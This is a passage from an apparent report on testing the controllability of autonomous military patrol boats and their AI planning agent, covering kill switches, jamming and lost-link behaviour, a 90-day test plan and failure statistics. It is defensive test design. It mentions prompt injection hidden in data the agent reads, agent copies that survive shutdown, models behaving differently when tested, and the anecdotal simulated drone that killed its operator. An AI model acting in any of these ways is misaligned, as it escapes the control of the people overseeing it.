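A machine's lost-link behaviour can fail too. On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost contact with a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight. It should have returned to its airfield, but because of what the Navy called a software issue, it flew about 37 kilometres and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators eventually regained control from another ground station and brought it back.

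Nobody was jamming the Fire Scout, but in Ukraine both armies jam drones along the whole front. Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with electronic warfare a major cause. According to Chomsky, Anduril says that jamming and other electronic attacks early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Anduril has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells drones designed to survive jamming. Hit rates also depend on satellite navigation as well as the control link, so the figure doesn't show how many of the commander's stop commands would get through.

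Drone makers have responded to jamming in two ways. Some drones unspool a thin optical fibre behind them, which radio jamming can't affect, so the operator can still call off an attack until the last moment. Others use AI to continue towards the target after losing the signal, and from then on a kill switch can't stop them. The fibre limits a drone's range and can snag or break, which makes it a poor choice for boats that patrol for days.

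Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that armed forces want autonomy most where communications fail, which is also where nobody can step in if the AI makes a mistake. Lawful use of autonomy in those conditions therefore depends heavily on what the weapon does when it is out of contact.

### Stop or carry on?

If a boat stops whenever it loses contact, anyone with a strong enough jammer can disable it, but if it carries on, nobody can recall it. No lost-link setting avoids both problems, so the commander has to decide which is worse for each patrol.

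Whether a boat should stop when it loses contact depends partly on how often it fails dangerously under jamming, which the supplier has probably never measured. At one dangerous failure per 600 boat-days, the chance of a failure during a one-hour gap in contact is roughly one in 14,400. Suppose a needless stop costs $10,000 in towing and lost patrol time. Stopping is then worth the money only if an unstopped failure would do more than $144 million of damage on average, which seems to favour carrying on. But if failures are 100 times as likely under jamming, the threshold drops to $1.44 million, and the damage from hitting a ferry would easily exceed that.

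The calculation also assumes that contact is lost by chance. An enemy who learns that the boats stop when jammed will jam them just before he wants to pass. Stopping then means losing whatever the boats were guarding, rather than paying a towing bill. It might therefore be reasonable for the same boats to stop in peacetime and carry on in wartime, as long as someone remembers to change the setting.

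The commander can reduce the problem by controlling movement and weapons separately. A boat that loses contact could lock its gun and follow a route that a person approved in advance. It would report what it saw once the link returned, and it couldn't start an attack that nobody could stop. An enemy could still disarm the squadron by jamming it, but could no longer leave it adrift.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small flying weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out about 110 kilometres, search some 160 square kilometres and attack anything that matched its library of targets. CNAS reports that LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link would have let operators intervene,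 but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

### The switch as a target

Like a data link of that kind, a kill switch gives an enemy something to attack. Since the boats check every stop command's signature and serial number, an enemy may find it easier to make the watch officer press the button than to fake a command.

In June 2021, someone faked the tracking signals of HMS Defender, a British destroyer, and a Dutch frigate, so that both appeared to be approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed them in port at Odesa. The same trick could make a non-existent ferry appear in front of a patrol boat. An officer with nine seconds to act should stop the boat, so an enemy could shut it down without having to fake the stop command. Requiring officers to confirm every ferry by camera would defeat the trick but delay the stop by seconds when the ferry is real.

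Enemies can also exploit lost-link behaviour. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone, largely intact. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that his side had jammed the drone's control link and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody outside the two governments can settle the matter. But the method he described would endanger any machine that uses satellite navigation to return home when it loses contact. Drifting is safer in this respect because it doesn't require a position.

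Despite these dangers, the switch is clearly worth having for peacetime patrols, but in front of a capable enemy, whether it is worth having depends on how well the squadron protects it. On the figures used so far, the squadron has about 12 dangerous failures a year and the switch stops about eight. Suppose the enemy has a 3 percent chance per year of forcing one shutdown, the earlier figure for capturing one of three stop devices. That shutdown would have to do about 260 times as much harm as an unstopped failure before the switch did more harm than it prevented. In a war the chance might be 50 percent, and the threshold would fall to about 16 times. A shutdown that lets an attacker reach a crewed warship could do more harm than that.

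### Limits on time and area

Time and area limits need no communications link. According to CNAS, the US military has long restricted its autonomous weapons by search area, search duration and target type. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) collects 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems for the US Navy's research office and sorts them into 13 categories, with mission duration and geographic extent in a separate category from loss of command and control. This separation is useful because a commander can tighten the limits even when she can do nothing about the link.

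Halving a boat's time limit cuts the area it can reach to a quarter, because that area grows with the square of the time. At 30 knots, a boat can reach any point in about 9,700 square kilometres of open sea within an hour, but only about 600 square kilometres within 15 minutes.

In the harm formula, limits reduce *b*, the harm from an unstopped failure. With 65 percent of failures stopped and an unstopped failure 100 times as harmful as a stopped one, the expected harm per failure is about 36*a*. If tight limits cut that ratio to 20, the expected harm falls to just under 8*a*. To get the same improvement from the switch alone, the squadron would have to stop about 93 percent of failures. It is probably much easier to keep the boats away from the ferry lane than to get tired officers to stop that many failures.

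Someone has to renew a short time limit, though, and the renewal has to travel over the same link. If the boats stop after 15 minutes without a renewal, an enemy can stop them by jamming the link for 15 minutes. That is better than stopping after five missed heartbeats, because the enemy has to jam for much longer, which gives the Navy time to locate the jammer or send a crewed vessel. An area limit is less reliable when a boat loses its satellite position, because the boat then has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and currents make that estimate steadily worse. Its permitted area should shrink as the uncertainty grows.

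Limits also don't protect people inside the permitted area. Limits worked well for CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. CNAS judges that the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low, because the mine did not target surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The patrol boats, however, have to work among fishing boats. However small the commander makes their area, it will usually contain people the patrol boats must identify correctly.

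## Which controllability checks would fill the testing window?

The four probabilities in the stopping chain were guesses, but the squadron can measure them during the testing window. Testers can plant faults, cut radio links and press the stop button thousands of times. The Pentagon has published guidance for much of this work, but each programme sets its own pass marks, and the guidance mostly doesn't cover language models.

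### What the Pentagon asks of testers

The services' operational testers must follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The department also has two advisory guidebooks for developmental testers, who work with the engineers while a system is still changing. They are the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and a guidebook on autonomous systems (September 2025).

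The manual requires testers to measure how well users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and to find out whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. These two measurements correspond to the first two steps of the stopping chain, where the squadron is weakest.

The February guidebook covers overriding a system more directly. It says testers should assess the means of disengaging or deactivating the system, which for the squadron means testing the kill switch itself. The manual focuses more on systems already in the field. It requires operational testers to support the monitoring of these systems, for instance through automatic disengagement and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

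Testers who follow the manual count how often a system performs unintended tasks and evaluate what its errors could lead to. The September guidebook recommends using simulated enemies to probe for weaknesses. It also recommends testing after acceptance, because complete testing before then is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. The February guidebook warns that a model and its data may need validating again if a developer deliberately changes the model after fielding. The services therefore have to keep test teams and equipment that they would normally give up.

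The manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. It therefore doesn't cover the planning agent, or the boats if the supplier trained their steering with reinforcement learning. The February guidebook leaves generative AI to a future edition, and the September one covers only systems that act physically, so the squadron has to design the agent's checks itself.

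The guidance may also change soon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes large staff cuts at the Pentagon office that issued the manual. The office had 173 programmes to oversee in 2025. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Twenty small boats would probably not be among the 173, so the commander would depend on the Navy's own testers.

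According to GAO, the Pentagon planned in March 2026 to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year. Entries up to April in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* record no change to the February guidebook. But they don't mention the September guidebook, so the log is weak evidence that the other documents are still in force. The commander's staff should check each document again before writing it into a contract.

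### A plan for the 90 days

The following plan and most of its pass marks are invented. The commander should have the pass marks in writing before day 1, because people who have already seen a result of 5.4 seconds will find reasons to accept 5.5. The September guidebook similarly advises documenting acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment.

Before any boat moves under AI control, testers tie each one up at the pier, run its engine and press every stop device. For the rest of the first 15 days they work mainly on a bench, connecting one boat's real computers, radios and gearbox lever to a simulator that supplies false sensor readings. An automatic rig that commands one stop a minute completes 1,440 a day. Testers can also freeze the steering computer, fill its memory or unplug a sensor, then check that the stop still works.

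Testers should also change the system's clock. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters flying across the Pacific lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they reached the international date line, according to Wood's *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023). All six got home, but a few hours of bench testing with a false clock might have found the fault before they took off.

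Bench tests should also cover target recognition. The manual requires test data that the developers never see. For the boats, that might be 5,000 pictures of local ferries, fishing boats and naval launches, some taken through a salt-crusted lens. If the supplier has trained its software on those pictures, a high score may show only that the software has memorised them.

Simulation can cover thousands of patrols overnight, but someone has to check the simulator against real boats at sea. If a simulated boat coasts 60 metres and a real one coasts 89, then in every simulated near miss with a ferry, a real boat would come closer to the ferry than the simulation shows.

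From day 16 to day 35, the boats run on a closed stretch of water with their guns unloaded. A safety officer carrying a separate stop device follows in a crewed chase boat. The first runs use one boat at 5 knots and the last use all 20 at 30 knots.

The commander's draft requirement is 99.9 percent reliability in each of five conditions. Demonstrating this takes about 3,000 stops without a failure in each condition, or 15,000 in all, which is 750 per boat. If a run-up, stop, coast and restart takes ten minutes, every boat has to run for a little over six hours a day for 20 days, which is barely possible. One of the conditions is two-metre waves at night. Each boat needs 25 hours in those conditions, and the squadron can't control when they occur.

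Testers also steer the boats toward the edge of the ferry lane to see whether the runtime monitor takes over. The February guidebook warns that a monitor creates new ways to fail. It may not detect in time that the AI has become unreliable, or the monitor and the AI may interact badly. For example, if the monitor hands control back as soon as a boat has drifted clear of the lane, the AI could steer for the same waypoint, trip the monitor again and repeat this until the fuel runs out.

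Ordinary crews take over on day 36. The February guidebook advises assessing training on representative users rather than engineers, contractors or specially chosen "golden" crews. The squadron's own sailors stand four-hour watches for 20 days, 120 watches in all. Testers secretly plant a fault in 30 of them, for example by making a boat turn slowly towards a buoy that stands in for a ferry.

Even this trial overstates how well the crews would perform in service. On the earlier figures, the squadron would have a real dangerous failure about once in 30 days. The crews in the trial face such failures 45 times as often, so they will probably watch their screens more closely.

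On other watches, testers jam the radio link or put a false ferry on the tracking display. An officer who stops a boat for a false ferry has done the right thing. Testers should therefore count the stop as a success for the enemy rather than a mistake by the crew, and time how long the crew takes to get the boat moving again.

A few of these days should be unscripted. The February guidebook recommends free play, in which the boats, the crews and an opposing side all act without set moves, because unplanned behaviour can come from any of them. It also notes that there is no ready-made way to measure such behaviour. Testers will have to log whatever looks strange and investigate each case.

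A hostile test team works from day 56 to day 65. The team should report to neither the supplier nor the squadron, and it should get a boat to take apart, since an enemy may capture one. Its members try to stop boats without authority and to block authorized stop commands. They also attack the planning agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads, such as a ship's name or a weather report. The team's failure would be encouraging, but a real enemy may have more time and other ideas.

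The hostile team can use a new manual for cyber developmental testing from the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War. Jamison reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026) that the manual covers all the department's systems, so it should apply to the planning agent's servers even though the AI manual excludes the agent.

The supplier delivers its fixes in one batch on day 66. From then until day 80, testers run regression tests on the new version, starting with every test the old version failed. The last ten days are a reserve for bad weather, broken boats or another round of fixes. If nothing goes wrong, the boats spend those days on practice patrols.

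The 90 days should be a minimum. Otherwise a supplier could keep half the boats in the workshop until the window ended and then claim the squadron had used up its time. The contract could count only days when at least 15 boats were fit to run, and it should require the squadron to complete every check as well as the full period.

The contract should also encourage the supplier to admit faults early. Wood argues that if the public or the customer punishes every failure, engineers will hide errors instead of reducing them. He was responding to a 2023 story about a simulated Air Force drone that killed its operator to score more points. The colonel who told the story later said it was only a thought experiment. Wood writes that if a test had really produced that result, the developers should have fixed the problem instead of abandoning the project, because tests exist to find such behaviour.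 The squadron could let the supplier report faults without penalty until day 66, and charge it heavily for any it knowingly hid.

### The checks and their pass marks

The pass marks below follow the commander's draft requirement where it gives a figure.

| Check | Condition | Measure | Pass mark | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop latency | The five conditions in the draft requirement | Seconds from button press to safe state, using sensors on the gearbox and gun | 99 percent of stops within 4.4 s | Stops have some time to spare |
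| Missed stops | The same runs | Commands that don't bring the boat to its safe state within 5 s | None in 3,000 per condition | The switch meets the 99.9 percent figure in those conditions |
| False stops | 20 boats on patrol for 20 days | Stops that nobody ordered and no fault required | No more than 10 | The boats are usable |
| Behaviour after a stop | Two hours adrift in a current; a stop in a line of boats 100 m apart | Lights, position reports, gun lock, collisions | Reports every 10 s, lights on, gun locked, no collisions | A stopped boat is not a new danger |
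| Lost-link behaviour | 200 cuts in the link, lasting from 10 s to 2 h | Seconds until the gun locks and the set behaviour begins | Within 8 s every time | The boat follows the commander's choice when no command can reach it |
| Unauthorised stop commands | Forged and replayed commands; a stolen device that the squadron has cancelled | Boats that obey | None | These attacks don't work |
| Crew response | 30 planted faults in 120 watches | Seconds until the officer presses the button | 27 within 8 s | Ordinary crews can use the switch in time |
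| Safe restart | Power cut, computer restart, new tasking, release by one person | Boats that move | None | A stop lasts until two authorised people end it |
| Agent: revoked access | Ten copies working, with open connections and unexpired passes | Requests that any system accepts after the cut-off | None after 5 s | The agent can't reach the boats |
| Agent: queued orders | Taskings waiting on servers, delayed by satellite or stored on boats | Agent taskings that a boat starts or continues after a recall | None | The recall covers orders already on their way |
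| Agent: surviving processes | Automatic restart switched on; 20 hidden dummy copies | Copies running after 5 s and after 24 h | None | The shutdown finds unlisted copies and they stay off |

Missed stops and false stops need separate pass marks because a supplier can improve one at the expense of the other. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical detector whose developer earns a bonus for catching attacks. The developer then penalises missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. If the boats' contract limited only missed stops, the supplier could meet it with boats that stop whenever the signal flickers.

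The squadron is most likely to fail the crew response check, but failure doesn't have to mean rejecting the boats, because the result can help set their operating envelope. Suppose the officers needed up to 20 seconds to catch 27 of the 30 faults. A boat at 30 knots would travel about 475 metres from the start of a fault to a full stop. The commander could keep the boats at least 500 metres from ferries, lower their speed or give each officer fewer boats to watch.

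The same 30 faults can also provide the programme's most useful single figure, the share of faults in which the crew stops the boat in time. To measure it, testers would let each fault run until the boat stops or reaches its buoy. If the crew succeeds in 20 of the 30, the squadron's *q* is about 0.67, which includes the effect of any delays at the console or on the link that separate checks would miss. Testers should run some of the faults under jamming, when stopping the boat is hardest.

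The restart check must include a boat under tow because of the Channel Islands Harbor accident. The queued-orders check must include a recall that arrives before the order it cancels.

The dummy copies in the last check show whether the search works. If the shutdown script finds no hidden copies, that could mean there are none or that the script missed them. If it shuts down only 18 of the 20 dummies, the squadron knows the script doesn't work reliably.

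All the agent checks measure things outside the language model, such as whether a server rejects its requests. Their results don't depend on whether the model cooperates, which is useful because a model that detects a test might behave differently.

### The X-62A

The US Air Force has already tested AI in a fighter jet with people ready to take over. In 2023, its Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the X-62A, a modified F-16, for the first close-range dogfights between an AI and a human pilot. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to the Air Force's own account, Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024).

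Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and a pilot would not have had time to notice a mistake and correct it.

Calspan, one of the contractors, reports in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* that the aircraft can also automatically disengage the test system if it detects unsafe commands, and that its original flight control computer keeps running alongside that system. The patrol boats' runtime monitor and separate stop relay would play similar roles.

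The pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, which is a good sign for the AI but doesn't show how well the switch would have worked. If the squadron only waits for real failures, it could also finish its 90 days without ever needing the switch, so its testers have to plant faults.

The 21 flights also provide little evidence about the reliability of any one version of the AI, because the software kept changing, as suited a research project. According to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, the design of the safety trip system allowed the team to update an AI agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. This was presumably possible because the safeguards didn't depend on the agent being changed.

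In later tests, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. In a parallel campaign, the Air Force tested constraints meant to keep an AI within operator-set limits. Eight flights can show that an intercept is possible, but they are too few to show how often the weapon goes wrong, which a commander needs to know before accepting it.

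### Freezing the version

The squadron needs test results that describe the boats it will receive, so at some point the supplier has to stop changing the boats. The plan freezes the stop path (the buttons, radios, relay, fuel valve and gearbox) from day 16, and the rest of the boat and the planning agent from day 66.

A freeze has to cover more than the source code. The Department of Defense notes that training a model several times on the same data may produce different models. Compressing a model to fit a boat's small computer can also change its performance, so testers should freeze the compressed copy that runs on the boat. They should freeze the hardware too, because a new propeller could change how far a boat coasts. For the planning agent, the freeze covers the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its permissions.

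The squadron can check the freeze with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a set of files. Altering even one character in the files changes the code. Each boat reports its code before a patrol, and the watch officer doesn't launch the boat if the code differs from the one on its acceptance certificate.

Charts and tide tables are harder to handle, because they have to change and an error in them can send a boat onto a sandbank. The squadron could keep the format fixed and test every new chart in the simulator before loading it.

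The later the supplier freezes the AI, the less testing the final version gets. The earlier figure of 1,800 boat-days assumed that 20 boats ran every day on one version. If the supplier changes the AI on day 66, the final version gets at most 500 boat-days. At one dangerous failure per 600 boat-days, the testers would probably see one failure or none. If the supplier froze everything on day 36, the final version would get up to 1,100 boat-days, but faults that the crews and the hostile team found would stay in the boats. The later freeze seems better for a new design, which is likely to have faults worth fixing, but the earlier one might be better for a tenth batch of proven boats.

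Regression tests are worth their 15 days even if most fixes work. Suppose an update removes a fault that causes a quarter of all dangerous failures, but has a 10 percent chance of introducing one that triples the original failure rate. The expected rate after the update is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.975 times the original, so the update hardly helps on average. If regression tests catch 80 percent of the harmful updates and the squadron rejects those, the expected rate for the updates it accepts falls to about 0.80 times the original.

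### What an update does to the evidence

After fielding, the supplier will want to release updates, and each one invalidates some of the test results. The 15,000 stops still count if the update does not change the stop path, though it would be sensible to repeat a few hundred. If the update changes the AI, the estimate of how often it fails dangerously no longer holds.

The crew response results may also lapse. A redesigned screen could hide a fault that officers used to spot. Even a more reliable AI could make officers slower to respond, because they would have less reason to watch it.

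The amount of retesting should depend more on what an update affects than on how many lines it changes. An update that redraws every icon on the console might need a day of testing with a few crews, but if one line changes in the rules for leaving the drifting state, the squadron should repeat all the stop and restart checks. The manual requires programme managers to set the criteria for new tests after fielding, so the commander can ask to see them before she accepts the boats.

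Security fixes often can't wait for a full set of tests. If someone finds a way to forge stop commands, the squadron has to choose between boats that an enemy can switch off and boats with untested software. It could install the fix at once and limit the boats to unarmed daylight patrols until the regression tests are finished. The hostile team should attack the new version too, because a hurried fix may introduce a new vulnerability.

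The Department of Defense suggests fielding AI in phases, and the squadron could likewise install each update on two boats first. Thirty days with two boats is only 60 boat-days, in which a failure that occurs once in 600 boat-days has about a 10 percent chance of appearing. This trial would catch a very bad update but not one that is slightly worse than the previous version. The squadron should keep the previous version ready to reload and practise reloading it during the testing window.

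A frozen version can also become less reliable as conditions around it change. For example, a lens might get dirty, or a fishing fleet might buy new boats unlike any in the training pictures. The February guidebook recommends performance thresholds that trigger intervention.

If the squadron normally has one dangerous failure every 30 days, a threshold of two would be too low, because chance alone would produce two or more in about 26 percent of 30-day periods. Chance would produce four or more in only about 2 percent. If the true rate had quadrupled, the squadron would reach four in about 57 percent of 30-day periods. A commander who chose a threshold of four would therefore rarely ground the boats because of chance alone, but might take a month or two to notice that the failure rate had quadrupled.

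## How much can ninety days without a failure prove?

A testing period without a failure proves much more about the kill switch than about the AI, because testers can press the switch whenever they like but have to wait for dangerous failures to happen on their own. Each case has its own simple formula.

### Pressing the switch

Suppose the switch works in a share *R* of presses. If presses don't affect one another, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. Testers can claim reliability *R* at confidence *C* once a switch with exactly that reliability would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of such a long clean run:

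*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Engineers call this the success run theorem. Jose (2023) gives two examples: 22 trials without a failure show 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, and 59 show 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, showing 99 percent reliability takes 299 presses without a failure, and showing the commander's 99.9 percent takes 2,995. Spread over 20 boats and 90 days, that is fewer than two presses per boat per day. The commander's draft requirement covers five conditions separately, which raises the figure to about eight presses per boat per day.

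A confidence level of 95 percent means that a switch with exactly 99.9 percent reliability would pass the trial without a failure about one time in 20, and a less reliable switch would pass less often. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the switch is at least 99.9 percent reliable. That probability also depends on what people knew about the switch before the trial.

The trial can also reject a good switch. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting a bad system from the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. Suppose the boats' switch misses once in 10,000 presses, a tenth of the rate the commander allows. Its chance of completing 3,000 presses in each of the five conditions without a miss is only about 22 percent. For a 90 percent chance of passing,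 the supplier would need a switch that misses about once in 142,000 presses.

The commander could allow one miss in each condition, but the testers would then need about 4,740 presses per condition to support the same claim. The switch that misses once in 10,000 presses would pass about 65 percent of the time. Each boat would have to run for almost ten hours a day during the 20 days of stop trials, instead of a little over six. She should probably accept the longer trials, because her superiors will soon look for a way around a rule that usually rejects good equipment.

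### Waiting for dangerous failures

For failures that nobody triggers, let λ be the average number per day across the fleet. If they occur at random and λ stays constant, the chance of seeing none in *T* days is e^(−λ*T*). Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

λ = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

After 90 days without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/90 per day, or one every 30 days. That is the rate in the made-up example used so far, one failure per 600 boat-days. So even the best possible result would only just rule out a rate of 12 dangerous failures a year, and it couldn't rule out one every 31 days.

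A record with failures in it gives a weaker bound:

| Dangerous failures in 90 days | Highest compatible rate at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | One every 30 days |
| 1 | One every 19 days |
| 2 | One every 14 days |
| 3 | One every 12 days |

These rates apply only if the boats keep operating at the same tempo as in the trial. If they ran for eight hours a day during the trial and then patrol round the clock, one failure every 30 days becomes one every 10.

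The bound is the pessimistic end of what the record allows. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) instead gives an estimate for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period *t*₀ without a failure, her probability of a further period *t* without one is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 90 days without a failure, she should therefore expect a 50 percent chance of a failure in the next 90 days and only about a 20 percent chance of a further year without one.

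Doubling the length of a failure-free test only halves the failure rate it can rule out, so longer tests don't help much when the target is very low. On the Pentagon's default scale, the risk of a fatal collision is "high" unless its probability over a boat's life is below one in 1,000. If each boat serves for ten years and patrols every day, 20 boats would need about 1,500 years without a collision to show by patrolling alone that the probability is that low.

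Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made the same calculation for an aircraft system that should have a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. The squadron's target is far less strict than an airliner's, and 1,800 boat-days without a failure in her window would be good evidence that the boats don't fail every few weeks.

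Testing and repairing the software doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system whose developers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so the faults found later are rarer, and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

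### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, and the squadron's often won't be. One of the commander's five conditions is a stop of all 20 boats at full speed. Testers who press the fleet-wide button 150 times will record 3,000 boat stops. But if the most likely fault is in the console or transmitter that all the boats share, those stops count as only 150 independent trials, which show about 98 percent reliability instead of 99.9 percent.

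Combined results can also hide a rare fault on one boat. Suppose a loose connector makes one boat miss one stop in 100 in heavy waves and none in calmer water. That boat would still have about a 22 percent chance of completing its 150 wave trials without a miss. The figure for 20 boats is an average, so the testers should also check each boat's record and inspect any boat that behaves oddly.

Independence matters most when a supplier counts on a back-up. Two stop mechanisms that each work 97 percent of the time reach 99.9 percent together only if their failures are unrelated. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also show that a long test can easily miss this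 correlation. Two programs might each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A century of testing would still most likely show no joint failure. Testers can avoid assuming independence by testing the two mechanisms together, in the same salt water, and counting the result as one trial.

The test conditions also have to match those of real use. An engineer who knows that a crane has lifted 50 tonnes can be fairly sure that it will lift 40, but passing a harder test gives no such assurance about software. Machine learning makes this worse, because a small change in the input can change the output. This is one reason the Department of Defense considers traditional comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components.

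*CUBICS* (2026) presents a method for estimating how machine-learning components perform in different situations, rather than relying on a single overall failure rate. The squadron could likewise separate its days by weather. If 81 of the 90 clean days were clear and nine were foggy, the upper bound on the failure rate is one every 27 days in clear weather and one every three days in fog. A commander who expects to patrol mostly in fog has learned very little, which she can't see from the total of 90. She also has no data on how the system performs in a real war, in which the enemy chooses what weather to fight in and what jamming to use.

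Splitting the record like this requires detailed logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers records in which an assessor knows how many failures occurred but not which kinds. With two failures and two possible kinds, there are three ways to divide them. A cautious assessor calculates the confidence for each division and uses the lowest. If the boats' logs show that something went wrong on day 40 but not whether it was dangerous, the squadron should assume it was.

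Both formulas also require the system to stay the same. The squadron's test plan accepts the supplier's fixes on day 66, which leaves 25 days for the final version. Even if those 25 days pass without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be about one every eight days. Adding the earlier 65 days would assume that the fixes did not make the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini reject that assumption for safety-critical software, because a bad fix can make the software worse by any amount and only a long clean run afterwards can show that it hasn't.

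An enemy who adapts is the hardest case, because he doesn't produce failures at random. Suppose one in a million combinations of radar echo and ship's name makes a boat turn the wrong way. That combination will almost certainly never appear in peacetime testing. But an enemy who learns of it can use it to make the boats fail whenever he likes, so the 1,800 boat-days without a failure don't help predict how often they will fail against him.

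A clean record also proves less than it seems to when attacks can be repeated. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which an AI agent attempts a dangerous task with four steps and has failed ten times out of ten at each. The testers want to be 97.5 percent confident that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the claim for only ten.

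The same arithmetic should apply to people trying to break into the squadron's planning agent in four stages. An intruder who still has a stolen password after a failed attack keeps his progress. The calculation also assumes that no step becomes easier than it was in the test, which is a poor assumption about an enemy who learns from each attempt. The commander therefore shouldn't use the hostile test team's failures to calculate the probability that the boats will survive a war.

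### Stopping on a date or on the evidence

A fixed testing period sets only how long testing lasts, but both formulas depend on what testers do in that time. The Department of Defense wants to replace a series of scheduled tests with a continuous process driven by data. For the boats, this would mean accepting them after a required set of results. The commander might ask for the stop trials in all five conditions and 500 boat-days on the final version, including at least 100 in fog.

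Required test points also help the supplier, because good boats in good weather could finish early. But some faults take time to appear, however many trials are run. A bench rig can make 3,000 stops in little more than two days, which is too short for salt to corrode a connector or for a crew to get bored. A minimum number of days gives these problems time to show up, and it is harder for a superior in a hurry to reinterpret than a list of technical results.

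Any rule based on results must specify what happens after a bad one. Suppose the count of clean days restarts after each dangerous failure until the boats complete 90 in a row. A fleet that fails once every 300 days would need about 105 days on average to pass, and one that fails every 30 days would need about 573. The rule separates good boats from bad ones quite well, but the bad boats would eventually pass even if nobody fixed anything, and a second attempt alone roughly doubles the 5 percent risk of accepting them. The contract should limit the number of attempts or require a longer clean run on each new one.

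The stop trials have the same weakness. Suppose testers plan to accept the switch after 2,995 presses without a miss, but if they see exactly one miss, they continue to about 4,740 presses and accept the switch if there is no second miss. Either rule alone has a 5 percent risk of accepting a switch that is exactly 99.9 percent reliable. Combined in this way, the rules accept it about 7.6 percent of the time.

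A sequential test lets people look at the results as often as they like without this penalty. It can work like a series of bets. A tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets 80 percent of her money on a clean stop at each press, at odds that would be fair if the switch missed once in 1,000 presses. A clean stop adds 0.08 percent to her money, and a miss loses her the stake. If the switch misses at least once in 1,000 presses, the bets are fair or unfavorable to her, and her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. She can therefore accept the switch as soon as she has 20 dollars.

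With no misses, this takes 3,747 presses, about 750 more than the fixed trial, but a single miss doesn't end the test. Each miss adds about 2,000 presses. A switch that misses once in 10,000 presses would pass after about 4,700 on average.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate version of this bet to decide when to stop testing an AI agent. They reason that developers can fix or plan for failures they have already seen, so the remaining worry is the kinds nobody has seen. After each session, their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, and testing can stop when that limit falls below a chosen threshold. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. With a threshold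 of 10 percent, testing stopped after 3,045 sessions on average.

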